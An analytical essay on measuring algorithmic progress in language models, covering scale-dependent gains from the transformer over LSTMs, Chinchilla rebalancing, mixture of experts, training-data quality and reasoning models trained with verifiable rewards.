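Suppose that an old method with compute C reaches a reducible loss of A · C^(−a), and that a new method's reducible loss follows the same kind of law with the numbers B and b. The new method matches the old one with some other amount of compute, C′, so

A · C^(−a) = B · C′^(−b)

Solving for C′ gives (B/A)^(1/b) · C^(a/b). The compute-equivalent gain is C divided by C′, which is

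f(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) · C^(1 − a/b)

If the two exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If b is larger than a, the gain keeps growing as long as both scaling laws hold.

For example, let a be 0.075 and b be 0.1, and suppose the two methods are equally good at 10¹² FLOP. The exponent on C is then 1 − 0.75, or 0.25.

| Old method's compute (FLOP) | New method's compute for the same loss | Gain |
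|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 10¹² | 1x |
| 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁵ | 10x |
| 10²⁰ | 10¹⁸ | 100x |
| 10²⁴ | 10²¹ | 1,000x |

The gain grows tenfold each time the old method's compute grows 10,000-fold. If that compute grows 4.1x a year, the gain grows by 4.1^0.25, or about 1.42x a year, even with no new ideas.

The middle column is more relevant to developers who have already switched, because it shows their own budgets. There the gain rises tenfold for each thousandfold rise in compute, so if a budget grows 4.1x a year, the gain grows about 1.6x a year. Both rates describe the same pair of lines. But when the slopes differ, "the gain at 10²⁰ FLOP" depends on which method has that budget. It is 100x if the old method does and about 460x if the new one does.

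### Measuring the slopes

Gundlach and colleagues trained three families of models: a plain one-layer LSTM, a transformer close to the 2017 design, and a modern transformer. They trained the transformers at 12 widths, with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs at 16 widths, with up to about 20 million. They trained all the models on 128-token passages from C4, a large collection of web text.

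The team trained each model on 40 tokens per parameter, twice what Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended, so that no run would stop before its compute-optimal point. For each family, they then took the lowest loss reached at each amount of compute and fitted a scaling law to those points. They set the irreducible loss E at 1.9 for all three families.

| Model | Coefficient A | Exponent | Reducible loss removed by 10x compute |
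|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 | 14% |
| 2017-style transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 | 19% |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 | 19% |

The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so almost all of the change in slope came with the switch to the transformer. The newer components mostly shifted the line rather than changing its slope.

The transformers' higher coefficients mean that they do worse at low compute. If the fitted lines are extended to less compute, the LSTM and the modern transformer are level at about 10¹³ FLOP, and the LSTM is better below that. Above it, the transformer's advantage grows. To reach a loss of 5.3, the transformer needs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP and the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much. At a lower loss, the gap was 29x.

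The 29x figure already seems to involve some extrapolation. The largest LSTM took about 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, by the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token. At the loss it reached, the published fits imply a gap of about 14x. For the gap to reach 29x, an LSTM would need more than 10¹⁸ FLOP, at least ten times as much as any the team trained. The gap clearly widens within the measured range, but it only roughly doubles from where the loss is 5.3.

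### From small models to the budgets of 2023

Gundlach and colleagues extended these lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023.

| Change | Gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7x | 16% |
| Smaller changes | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360x | 100% |

The first two changes together give 1,309x, or 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total averages about 2.1x a year from 2012 to 2023. These figures are from the current version of the paper. The total was twice as large, at 6,930x, in the first version and in the abstract by Gundlach and colleagues for the machine learning conference ICML. In both versions of the paper, two changes supply most of the total.

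The figures match the published slopes only if 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is the transformer's compute. An LSTM would then need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 1,300x as much, to equal a large transformer of 2023. If 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is instead the LSTM's compute, the published slopes imply that a transformer could match it with only about 230x less. Both comparisons are valid, but their results differ by a factor of almost six, and the phrase "the gain at 2023 budgets" doesn't specify which one is meant.

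Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's gain over the LSTM was about 77x at 2017 levels of compute. Larger compute budgets raised it to 1,309x over the next six years, assuming developers divided their compute well. That is a further 17x, or about 1.6x a year. On a logarithmic scale, roughly 60% of the transformer's advantage was already present in 2017, and the rest came as developers scaled it up.

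Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at a small scale of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over the period was only about 20x. They compare this with a 32x improvement in hardware over ten years, based on a doubling every two years. Their results suggest that better methods helped large developers far more than small ones.

### How a mistake became more expensive

Chinchilla rebalancing also has a gain that grows with compute, but for a simpler reason. Gundlach and colleagues calculated it from a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022:

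L = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28 + 1.69

The first term is the loss from having too few parameters (N), and the second is the loss from having too few training tokens (D).

With 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a developer who follows the advice of Kaplan and colleagues would train a model of about 50 billion parameters on 43 billion tokens. Its loss under the formula is 2.22, and more than four-fifths of the reducible part comes from training on too little text. The best use of the same compute is a model of about 6 billion parameters trained on 370 billion tokens. With the best split between parameters and tokens, a developer can reach a loss of 2.22 with 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, a 3.7x reduction in compute.

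The old advice puts most of any extra compute into model size, so the shortage of training data gets worse as budgets rise. By the same formula, correcting the advice yields almost no gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP, a 1.2x gain at 10²⁰ and a gain of more than 9x at 2 × 10²³. There is also a 2.6x gain at 10¹⁶, where the old advice makes the model too small.

This affects how much credit the transformer gets. The scaling experiments compare all three families at their best, and the early transformer comes out 1,309x better than the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues get 352x because they assume that early developers followed the poor advice, and they credit the correction separately. That is sensible in a history of what developers did. But someone interested in the architecture itself could credit it with the full 1,309x, or 88% of the total, and treat the rebalancing as correcting a mistake that had hidden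 part of the gain.

### Why is the transformer's slope steeper?

Unequal slopes are enough to make the gain grow with compute, but Gundlach and colleagues, who measured the difference in slopes, don't explain what causes it. Most earlier work gave little reason to expect a difference. Theorists have mainly attributed the slope to the training data, not the architecture. In 2017 Hestness and colleagues found that LSTMs and another recurrent design improved equally steeply with more data, and that using Adam instead of a simpler optimizer didn't change the slope either. In 2022 Bansal and colleagues found little difference in slope between transformers and transformer-LSTM hybrids on translation.

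The closest precedent is a 2021 study of speech models by another team, Droppo and Elibol. Their transformers improved more steeply with scale than their LSTMs, which were more efficient at small scales, producing the same pattern of crossing lines.

The transformer's advantage may have grown with compute because larger models gain more from distant context. An LSTM has to compress everything it has read into a fixed number of values, whereas a transformer can look back at each earlier token. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage about as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. A very small model is still learning common words and short phrases, so it may have little use for distant context. This is only a plausible guess, and Gundlach and colleagues' experiments used passages of 128 tokens, which contain little distant context.

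*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) emphasises the transformer's parallel processing, and argues that its benefit outweighs the overhead of the attention layers only at high compute. But parallel processing can't by itself explain the slopes in the table above, because the slopes depend on the number of operations, not on how long the operations take.

Nobody has yet shown which part of the transformer makes its advantage over the LSTM grow with compute. To find out, a team would have to add attention, residual connections and the other parts to an LSTM in turn and fit a new scaling law each time. If residual connections were responsible, for example, the removal of recurrence would explain much less of the gain.

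### The same models, with two rates of progress

When gains depend on scale, the rate of algorithmic progress also depends on which older method one compares against. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a larger model every year but always uses the same method, a modern transformer with mixture of experts. Compared with LSTMs, the developer's efficiency improves by about 63% a year. Compared with dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, the developer is twice as efficient every year, so the annual improvement is 0%.

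The earlier example, with exponents of 0.075 and 0.1, shows how this can happen. Suppose a developer using the new method increases compute 4.1x in a year. Someone using the old method would need to increase compute by 4.1^(4/3), or about 6.6x, to get the same fall in loss. Two observers who agree about the models and the budgets can then divide the credit differently. One who measures effective compute in units of the old method sees 6.6x growth, and attributes 4.1x to added compute and the remaining factor of 1.6 to better methods. One who uses units of the new method sees 4.1x growth and attributes all of it to added compute.

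The right comparison depends on the question. The LSTM is the natural reference for a historian who wants to know what would have happened without the transformer. A forecaster usually wants to know how much new ideas will add to what developers already have, so the reference should be a current model. Gundlach and colleagues point out that measured progress relative to an old method could stay rapid even if no one were finding improvements on the current one.

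This is a problem for estimates that fit a single rate to many years of models. If most of the measured gain comes from scaling up one old idea, the rate will fall when budgets stop growing, even if researchers have as many ideas as before. The rate could also fall for developers with growing budgets, if they measure progress against their own latest method.

### How far can small experiments be extended?

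The largest models in these experiments used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation to 2023 covers roughly five orders of magnitude. It is longer for the LSTM, because the hypothetical LSTM that matches a large transformer needs about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, eight orders of magnitude more than the largest LSTM tested. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, accepts the main point about scale but calls the extrapolation heroic. He notes that the difference in slope might itself change with scale, in which case measurements on tiny models would be a poor guide. He also says the project had little compute. The final experiments took three days on eight processors.

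Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the result depends on the slopes by making the difference between them 25% larger or smaller. If they keep the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its measured value and change only the losses at higher compute, the total gain ranges from 485x to 35,860x. If they let the whole line tilt, it ranges from 17x to 2.16 million x. The wider range is less informative because a line tilted that way no longer fits the losses they measured.

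Even the narrower range covers a factor of 74, so 3,360x is a very rough figure. The transformer's share varies much less. If the 3.7x from rebalancing and the 2.6x from smaller changes stay fixed, the transformer supplies 50x of a 485x total, or 63% on a logarithmic scale, and 78% of a 35,860x total. It therefore supplies most of the gain even when errors in the slope make any estimate of the total nearly useless. That conclusion is more sensitive to a poor choice of LSTM, or to gains missing from the list of smaller changes.

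The statistical fit is a lesser concern. The fitted exponents have margins of error of at most 0.001, and changing the irreducible loss from 1.6 to 2.2 affects the total much less than changing the slopes does. The team's exponent of 0.093 for the modern transformer is also near the lower end of the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that Porian and colleagues found with the same tokenizer. Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154, but with different data and a different tokenizer.

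#### Was the LSTM good enough?

The LSTM is harder to defend as a reference, although Gundlach and colleagues tried to treat it fairly. They tuned the learning rate separately for each family, trying eight rates at each of eleven widths. They also removed dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, after finding that a small LSTM reached a loss of 5.9 without it and 6.5 with it. A two-layer LSTM did worse than the one-layer version at every size they tested, and its slope was shallower.

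But these choices suit small models. A developer with millions of times more compute to spend on an LSTM would be unlikely to keep widening a single layer. The team also passed errors back through only 32 tokens at a time in the LSTM, a limit taken from earlier LSTM work, while the transformers could learn from all 128 tokens of a passage. This could have put the LSTM at a disadvantage that grew with model size.

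There is evidence that a better recurrent network would have come much closer to the transformer. In 2018 Chen and colleagues matched the transformer's translation quality with a redesigned recurrent network that took about 1.7 times as many processor-hours. Their networks were far larger than Gundlach and colleagues' models, so a gap of a hundredfold or more should have been easy to see. The two results do not directly conflict, because translation differs from general language modelling and involves short sentences. Still, they suggest that a good part of the 352x gain is over plain LSTMs rather than over recurrent networks in general.

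Gundlach and colleagues reply that they used a generic LSTM like those available in 2012 because they were measuring progress since 2012, and that earlier research found little benefit from most variations on the design. They concede that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the slope, but say that trying every setting for large LSTMs would cost too much. Their reply is a fair defence of their estimate for the whole period, but it doesn't justify attributing the 352x gain to the 2017 paper alone.

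#### What the list leaves out

The team tested only a handful of innovations and did not fit a separate scaling law for most of the small changes. They argue that reverting four of those changes at once barely altered the slope, so none of the four is likely to have a large effect on it alone. That is reasonable unless two of the changes affect the slope in opposite directions and offset each other. The test also does not cover innovations they left out.

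Their account stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, reasoning models and recent improvements to mixture of experts. The team accept that these could bring further gains that depend on scale. Ho argues that the explanation is hard to extend to later years, because capabilities improved in the year before his 2026 review although training compute grew little. Scaling up old ideas can't explain much of that improvement, so he thinks better data is the more likely cause.

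### Another way to sort innovations by scale

Sanderson and colleagues had already suggested that the largest gains depend on compute. They call an advance compute-dependent if it helps little or does harm at low compute but helps a lot at high compute, and compute-independent if it helps about equally at both. They class the transformer and mixture of experts as compute-dependent, and estimate from published results that the transformer gave a gain of 20x to 50x and mixture of experts 7x to 11x. They class rotary encodings and layer normalization as compute-independent, with estimated gains of about 1.7x each.

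These figures match Gundlach and colleagues' findings about which gains are large, but they are weak evidence about whether the gains grow with scale. The 20x and 50x for the transformer come from comparing it with the wasteful ensembles in the 2017 translation tests, not with single networks. These comparisons also use only one compute budget per method, so they can't show whether the gain grows with compute. The 11x for mixture of experts comes from comparing the processor time of DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.1, two models that differ in many other ways.

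Sanderson and colleagues ran experiments at two scales, with models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. The changes they tested included multi-query attention and sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. They did not test LSTMs or mixture of experts.

| Change | Classified as | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | Compute-dependent | 0.52x | 0.96x |
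| Multi-query attention | Compute-dependent | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Layer normalization | Compute-independent | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary encodings | Compute-independent | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| Both of these with FlashAttention | Compute-independent | 3.48x | 1.80x |

As predicted, the first two hurt the smaller model but barely hurt the larger one. However, the supposedly compute-independent changes helped the larger model less, and their combined gain nearly halved. Josephson, one of the paper's authors, reported a 3.5x gain for this combination, which is the result for the smaller model. If such gains keep shrinking with scale, small changes contribute even less at the frontier than experiments on small models suggest.

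That result is too uncertain to rely on. Every run lasted 50,000 steps regardless of model size, but a full-size version needs about 600,000, so the larger models may have been further from finishing their training. Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. In the larger model, sparse attention ended with a loss of 3.418, clearly better than the baseline's 3.542. By the paper's rule, a method that beats the baseline in the same number of steps should have a gain above 1x, but its table gives 0.964x.

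Sanderson and colleagues also noticed that their compute-dependent advances all seem to involve attention, though they warn that this could be a coincidence. Mixture of experts fits this pattern poorly, because it normally replaces the block that follows attention and leaves attention unchanged.

### Does mixture of experts also depend on scale?

Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture of experts gives a constant gain of about 2x, based on several earlier comparisons. Most of these showed a gain of 2x or less. One showed 3x, but it did not compare the models at equal compute. Forethought argues that the true gain is larger and grows with compute, and that the paper therefore understates how much progress depends on scale.

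The best evidence for this comes from *Towards Greater Leverage*, for which the Chinese company Ant Group trained more than 300 models to compare mixture-of-experts designs with dense ones. The paper varied the share of experts used for each token, the size of the experts and compute, and found that the gain over dense models rose as the share fell and as compute grew. For a design that uses about 3% of its experts for each token, the paper's fitted formula implies a gain of about 3x at 10¹⁸ FLOP, 5x at 3 × 10²⁰ and just over 7x at 10²².

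They then tested the last prediction by training two models on the same trillion tokens. One was a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which it uses 0.85 billion for each token, and the other was a dense model with 6.1 billion. Training the dense model took about seven times as much compute, but the mixture-of-experts model finished with a slightly lower loss and did slightly better on a set of other tests. This is much firmer evidence than the LSTM comparison, because the team extrapolated by less than a factor of 100 and then trained models at roughly the scale they had made predictions for. Because it is a single comparison, it confirms the size of the gain at that scale more directly than the rate at which the gain grows.

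Other estimates differ widely. Forethought cites another scaling study that puts the gain at 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP, four times what the Ant Group formula gives at a similar scale. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* derives the same theoretical exponents for these models as for dense ones, if one counts only the parameters in use. It also finds that choosing among many experts adds an overhead that shifts the line, which matters most when the number of experts is much larger than the number in use. The theory and the experiments may be compatible, because a gain can grow over the range of budgets that developers actually use even if the two lines would eventually become parallel.

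If the gain does grow as the Ant Group formula implies, ten times the compute raises it by only about a quarter, whereas the same increase roughly doubles the early transformer's advantage over the LSTM. For the imaginary developer who trains a larger mixture-of-experts model every year, with budgets growing 4.1x a year, progress relative to dense transformers would then be about 15% a year instead of 0%.

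With a gain of 7x instead of 2x, the transformer's share of the credit for 2023 would fall from 72% to about 60% on a logarithmic scale, and mixture of experts would supply around a fifth. Just three changes, the transformer, mixture of experts and Chinchilla rebalancing, would still account for more than 90% of the total.

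## How much of the gain came from better data?

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of web text, so their experiments could not detect any gain from better training data. They tried to account for that gain with estimates from other studies. But replacing poor text with good text, without changing the model, may greatly reduce the compute needed to reach a given test score. Some researchers think better data explains most of what the field calls algorithmic progress.

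### How developers improve training data

Much training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers extract the text by stripping out page code, menus and advertisements. They also delete duplicates, so that the model doesn't spend compute on repeated passages, and filter out poor pages. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied several published filters to a sample of Common Crawl. A filter for English kept 28% of the text. RefinedWeb, a set of simple rules that also removes repetitive pages and pages with hardly any common English words, kept 13%. DCLM-Baseline, which adds deduplication and a classifier trained to recognise good text, kept 2%.

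Some newer filters use a language model's ratings of text quality. *TBDFiltering* (2026) tested one by training Gemma 3 models on 172 billion tokens from three web datasets. The models did significantly better on eight common tests when trained on text selected by the filter than on text selected at random.

Developers also decide how to mix web pages with books, code and mathematics, and they add synthetic data, which is text that an AI model has written. In distillation, a small model learns from a larger model's output, which the developer still has to select carefully. *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) describes several ways to select it, such as keeping only worked solutions that reach the right answer, or concentrating on problems that the small model gets wrong.

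Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to train a model. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities and needed only 3% of the compute used to train that model. This gain of more than 30x leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes between data's quantity, quality, and coverage (the range of knowledge and skills it includes). These can conflict. For example, a strict filter improves quality but leaves less text to learn from, which becomes a problem for very large models.

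### Millidge's argument and the trouble with loss

In August 2025 Beren Millidge, who works in AI, argued that forecasters should divide AI progress into compute, algorithms and data, instead of calling everything except compute "algorithmic progress". He thought few recent changes in method had made a big difference. The main exception was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which depends heavily on data. His best example was Qwen3, a Chinese model that he considered practically identical to Meta's older Llama 2 in architecture and training setup, but far more capable. He also pointed to how much AI companies spend on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which produce it, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

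Millidge said that he had no detailed evidence, and the Qwen3 example is weaker than it looks. Qwen3's training data was larger as well as better, and training on more text also uses more compute. Much of the data also resembled the tests. Millidge compared the effect to coaching a child for an exam, and guessed that Llama 2 would still do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008. To test the role of data properly, he proposed using an old and a new training recipe on both old and new data with the same compute, and said he would bet that the data mattered more.

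Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, largely agreed with Millidge that better data had raised test scores. But in the discussion below his post, he said that better data only slightly improves a model's loss on a fixed text, which is what Ho and colleagues measured. A model trained on thousands of extra algebra solutions may do much better on a mathematics test but hardly any better at predicting the next word of an encyclopedia article. If Byrnes is right, better data explains little of the 22,000x gain that Ho and colleagues extrapolated.

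This also means that the gap between that 22,000x and Gundlach and colleagues' total does not set an upper limit on what data contributed. Their total was about 3.2 times smaller in the first version of their paper. Fogelson, one of Gundlach's co-authors, said that they did not claim data must fill the gap, let alone that it explains improvements in capability more broadly.

Byrnes roughly estimated what contributed to Karpathy's 600-fold reduction in the cost of matching GPT-2's test performance. He guessed 8x from better data, 5x from better learning algorithms, 6x from cheaper hardware and 2.5x from using that hardware more efficiently. He offered these figures only to show that his account was plausible.

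### Old and new recipes on old and new data

In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han published an experiment much like the one Millidge proposed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe and one public collection of text. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The earliest collection, OpenWebText, contains pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. For the latest, UltraFineWeb, the developers trained a classifier to predict which text would improve a model.

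They trained models with budgets of 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, all with the same tokenizer and maximum text length. At each budget they tried several model sizes and picked the one with the lowest loss on unseen text from the same collection. They could not compare losses across collections, because some text is easier to predict, so they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. The table shows the gains at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The joint total is their yearly figure compounded over six years.

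| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 12.0x | 1.51x |
| Model recipe | 3.7x | 1.24x |
| Both together | about 15x | 1.57x |

Patel and Han also scored all 49 combinations of recipe and collection at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and fitted a formula in which each recipe and each collection adds a fixed number of points to the score. This formula explained 88% of the variation, so a better collection seems to raise the score by a similar amount whichever recipe the developer uses. The remaining 12% includes random noise, since they trained each combination only once.

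However, gains that add up in points don't necessarily multiply when measured in compute. Multiplying 12.0x by 3.7x gives 44x, about three times the joint gain. This may be because very small models do little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions. For a gain of 44x, a model with the newest recipe and data would have to match the 2019 combination using only 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and even large improvements may barely raise scores at that scale.

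The gains from better data and the new recipe overlap, so it is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to data. If both separate gains are measured from the 2019 combination, improving the data first gives 12x, and the new recipe then adds only 1.25x. Changing the recipe first gives 3.7x, and better data then adds about 4x. Data's share of the joint gain is therefore between about 50% and 90% on a logarithmic scale, depending on the order. The share would be the same in either order only if the gains were independent.

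The comparison also leaves out the largest known improvements in method. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the 3.7x excludes the gain from switching away from recurrent networks. It also excludes the gain from Chinchilla rebalancing, because Patel and Han chose the best model size for every combination. The figure is most comparable to the 2.6x that Gundlach and colleagues credit to smaller changes, although that includes mixture of experts, which OLMo-2 does not use. Patel and Han's result is good evidence that better data did more than small changes in method, at least for small models on these tests, but not that it did more than the transformer.

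Patel and Han themselves warned against concluding that work on models mattered little. They think its main contribution was to make much larger amounts of compute usable, a benefit that hardly shows up in experiments with small models.

### Would the gain be as large for a big model?

The 12x figure depends heavily on the choice of test. In the experiment, the Pile did much worse than OpenWebText, though it was released later. The Pile includes medical papers, patents, court opinions and program code, which may help little with simple questions in everyday English. The ranking might well be different on a programming test.

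Tuning is a smaller concern. Patel and Han adjusted the learning rate but could not search every setting. OLMo-2's developers had published settings for small models, whereas Patel and Han had to estimate good learning rates for the older recipes. They think their error bars understate the true uncertainty about the recipes.

Scale is the most serious difficulty. Mohri and colleagues put the largest pretraining runs at around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 50 million times Patel and Han's largest budget. They found that the benefit of filtering can disappear with enough compute. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, applied five filters to it, and trained models of different sizes on each version for increasing lengths of time. The smallest model did better on most of the filtered versions, but models with 330 million parameters or more eventually reached their lowest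 loss on the unfiltered text.

Larger models even learned from deliberately damaged text. When Mohri and colleagues added web pages with the words in random order to the training data, the 330-million-parameter model did worse at first, but with enough training it usually outperformed the same model trained without them. The shuffled pages still showed which words tend to occur together.

Filtering may still help today, despite these results. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so training repeated the same text many times, and the unfiltered version won partly because it contained more distinct text. With larger samples, the unfiltered text won only after much more training. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would beat RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ FLOP, some 2,000 times the compute of the largest current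 runs. That estimate extrapolates far beyond their samples, which had at most 10 billion tokens, and they measured mainly loss.

The advantage of good data does not appear to shrink at intermediate scales. In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) trained models on nine datasets with a single recipe, using up to about 10²² FLOP. The differences in test scores between datasets grew as the models got bigger. A wider gap in scores does not necessarily mean a larger compute-equivalent gain, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that data quality stops mattering just above Patel and Han's compute budgets.

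The MixtureVitae collection ranked near the bottom with the smallest model, but with the largest it was about level with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. MixtureVitae contains a lot of mathematics, code and instructions, and almost all of its catching up came from two of the eleven tests. On the other nine, FineWeb-Edu still led by 0.64 to 0.59. Two developers could therefore disagree about which collection is better simply because they care about different tasks.

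The amount of text also matters more as models grow. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, training with 10¹⁹ FLOP takes about 6 billion tokens. OpenWebText has about 9 billion, so Patel and Han's models probably did not need to repeat it, and their 12x gain should mostly reflect the text's content rather than its amount. By the same rule, training with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 40 trillion tokens, and a developer with only OpenWebText would have to repeat it thousands of times. The advantage of a larger collection must therefore grow with compute, even if the advantage of a strict filter eventually shrinks.

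Gundlach puts more weight on how developers use data than on its quality. In *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, he notes that Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 on one test with fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, whereas the original had probably seen about 100 billion, including many repeats. Much of that reduction came from using fresh text and a better balance between model size and data. Gundlach suspects that quality alone gave only a 2x to 4x gain. His estimate depends on uncertain details of how OpenAI trained GPT-2, so Patel and Han's controlled comparison is better evidence. But Gundlach also suspects that FineWeb-Edu happens to suit the test Karpathy used, and a similar problem could inflate Patel and Han's 12x result.

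Developers can also make up for scarce data with better methods. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that, with no limit on compute, an improved training recipe performed as well with 200 million tokens as the standard recipe would with about a billion. How much credit data and methods each get therefore depends partly on which is scarce.

### Many small steps, or one large idea?

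If most of the improvement in data came from small steps, counting it makes progress look less dependent on a few large ones. Suppose we add the 12x gain from data to Gundlach and colleagues' account of 2012 to 2023 and attribute all of it to small steps. The transformer's share would fall from 72% to 55% on a logarithmic scale, and the share of small steps would rise from 12% to about a third. This estimate is very rough, because it mixes gains in loss with gains in test scores and the two periods only partly overlap. But even with a generous allowance for data, the transformer would remain the largest single contribution.

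It is less clear that the data steps were small. Each year's collection combines many decisions about extraction, duplicates and filters. Patel and Han compared whole collections, so their results don't show whether one decision produced most of the gain. Several of the best collections share the idea of filtering with a trained classifier. A historian could count that idea as one large step or count each new classifier as a separate step.

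Synthetic data and distillation are better candidates for a large idea. Ho considers them the strongest part of Millidge's case, because gains like DistilBERT's could help explain very large improvements in efficiency. But he is not convinced that they account for the measured gains, since some studies tried to exclude models trained this way and still found very fast progress. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, so their 12x figure does not measure its contribution.

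Researchers also disagree about whether synthetic data counts as data. A reader of Byrnes's post argued that it belongs with algorithms, because a better algorithm produces it. AlphaGo Zero generated its own practice games, and few people would attribute its success to data collection. On this view, some of the progress Millidge credits to data came from a few ideas about how to produce data.

The idea has limits. Forethought notes that models often learn less from AI-written text than from human writing, and that purely synthetic datasets often do worse than mixtures that include some human writing. Past improvements in quality mostly brought training data closer to the best that human experts can produce. Filtering can't raise quality beyond that level because it only selects from what already exists. Developers will have to create better examples themselves, which Forethought expects to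 be harder but possible.

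## Were reasoning models another large step?

Gundlach and colleagues' account of progress stops in 2023, a year before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. Developers train it to do this through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model learns from its own successful attempts at problems. If RLVR brought a gain anywhere near the transformer's, progress has continued to come in large steps since 2023.

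### How RLVR works

Researchers call the intermediate steps a chain of thought. They help because a transformer does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so a longer answer gives it more computation to spend on the problem. Even before 2024, users could ask a model to think step by step, but the results were unreliable. RLVR trains the model to reason in writing more effectively:

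1. The developer collects problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or programming tasks with tests.
2. The model makes several attempts at each problem. It picks its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. The program scores each final answer, typically 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the reasoning in successful attempts becomes more likely and the reasoning in failed ones less likely.
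5. The developer repeats this with many more problems.

If the model succeeds more often when it checks its work or abandons a bad approach, training makes those habits more common, and the answers get longer. Nobody has to grade the reasoning itself. Developers can also start with written examples of good reasoning. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Ho and Berg, 2025) describes o1's training as a combination of such examples and reinforcement learning.

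The method needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes. In common versions of the algorithm, an attempt counts as good only if it scored better than the model's other attempts at the same problem. If they all fail, the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. If a model makes 16 attempts at each problem and each attempt has a 10% chance of success, it solves 81% of the problems at least once. If the chance is 0.01%, it solves about one problem in 600, and nearly all the computation is wasted.

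### The largest rises since GPT-4

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index scores models using the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The table shows the largest increases in the record score after GPT-4, calculated from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026.

| Model | Release | Score | Rise over previous record |
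|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 |

OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on the same day, and o1-preview scored slightly lower, at 135.8. The record rose 12.7 points in the six months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1, then took almost a year to rise another 12.4. In the fifteen months before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no new record beat the previous one by more than 1.2 points.

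Epoch AI re-estimates all the scores when it adds new results, so small differences between models are unreliable. In an earlier edition, Claude Fable 5 scored just below GPT-5.5 Pro, but by September it was just above and held the record. The rise for o1 is too large for these revisions to erase. It was 5.9 points in the edition behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which covers models up to December 2025. The rise for o1-mini is less certain. It was only 4.1 points in that edition, where the previous record was higher because the edition dates a score of 132.3 for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to May 2024. The September data give the May version of that model only 127.2. Even in the September data, the 90% interval for o1-mini's score runs from 133.0 to 138.0, so its rise could have been as small as 3 points.

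The two rises are the largest only if the record starts with GPT-4. In the older edition, which goes back to 2021, GPT-3.5 raised the record by 8.7 points and GPT-4 by another 7.2. Those early scores have very wide intervals, but they suggest that rises of this size had happened before. Reasoning models were more unusual in how little extra training they needed. Ho and Berg think o1 and similar models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built on.

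### One step or a steeper trend?

The same Epoch AI analysis fitted two connected straight lines to the record scores and found that growth had sped up from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The best-fitting date for the change was 8 April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. Reasoning models therefore seem to have come too late to explain the speed-up.

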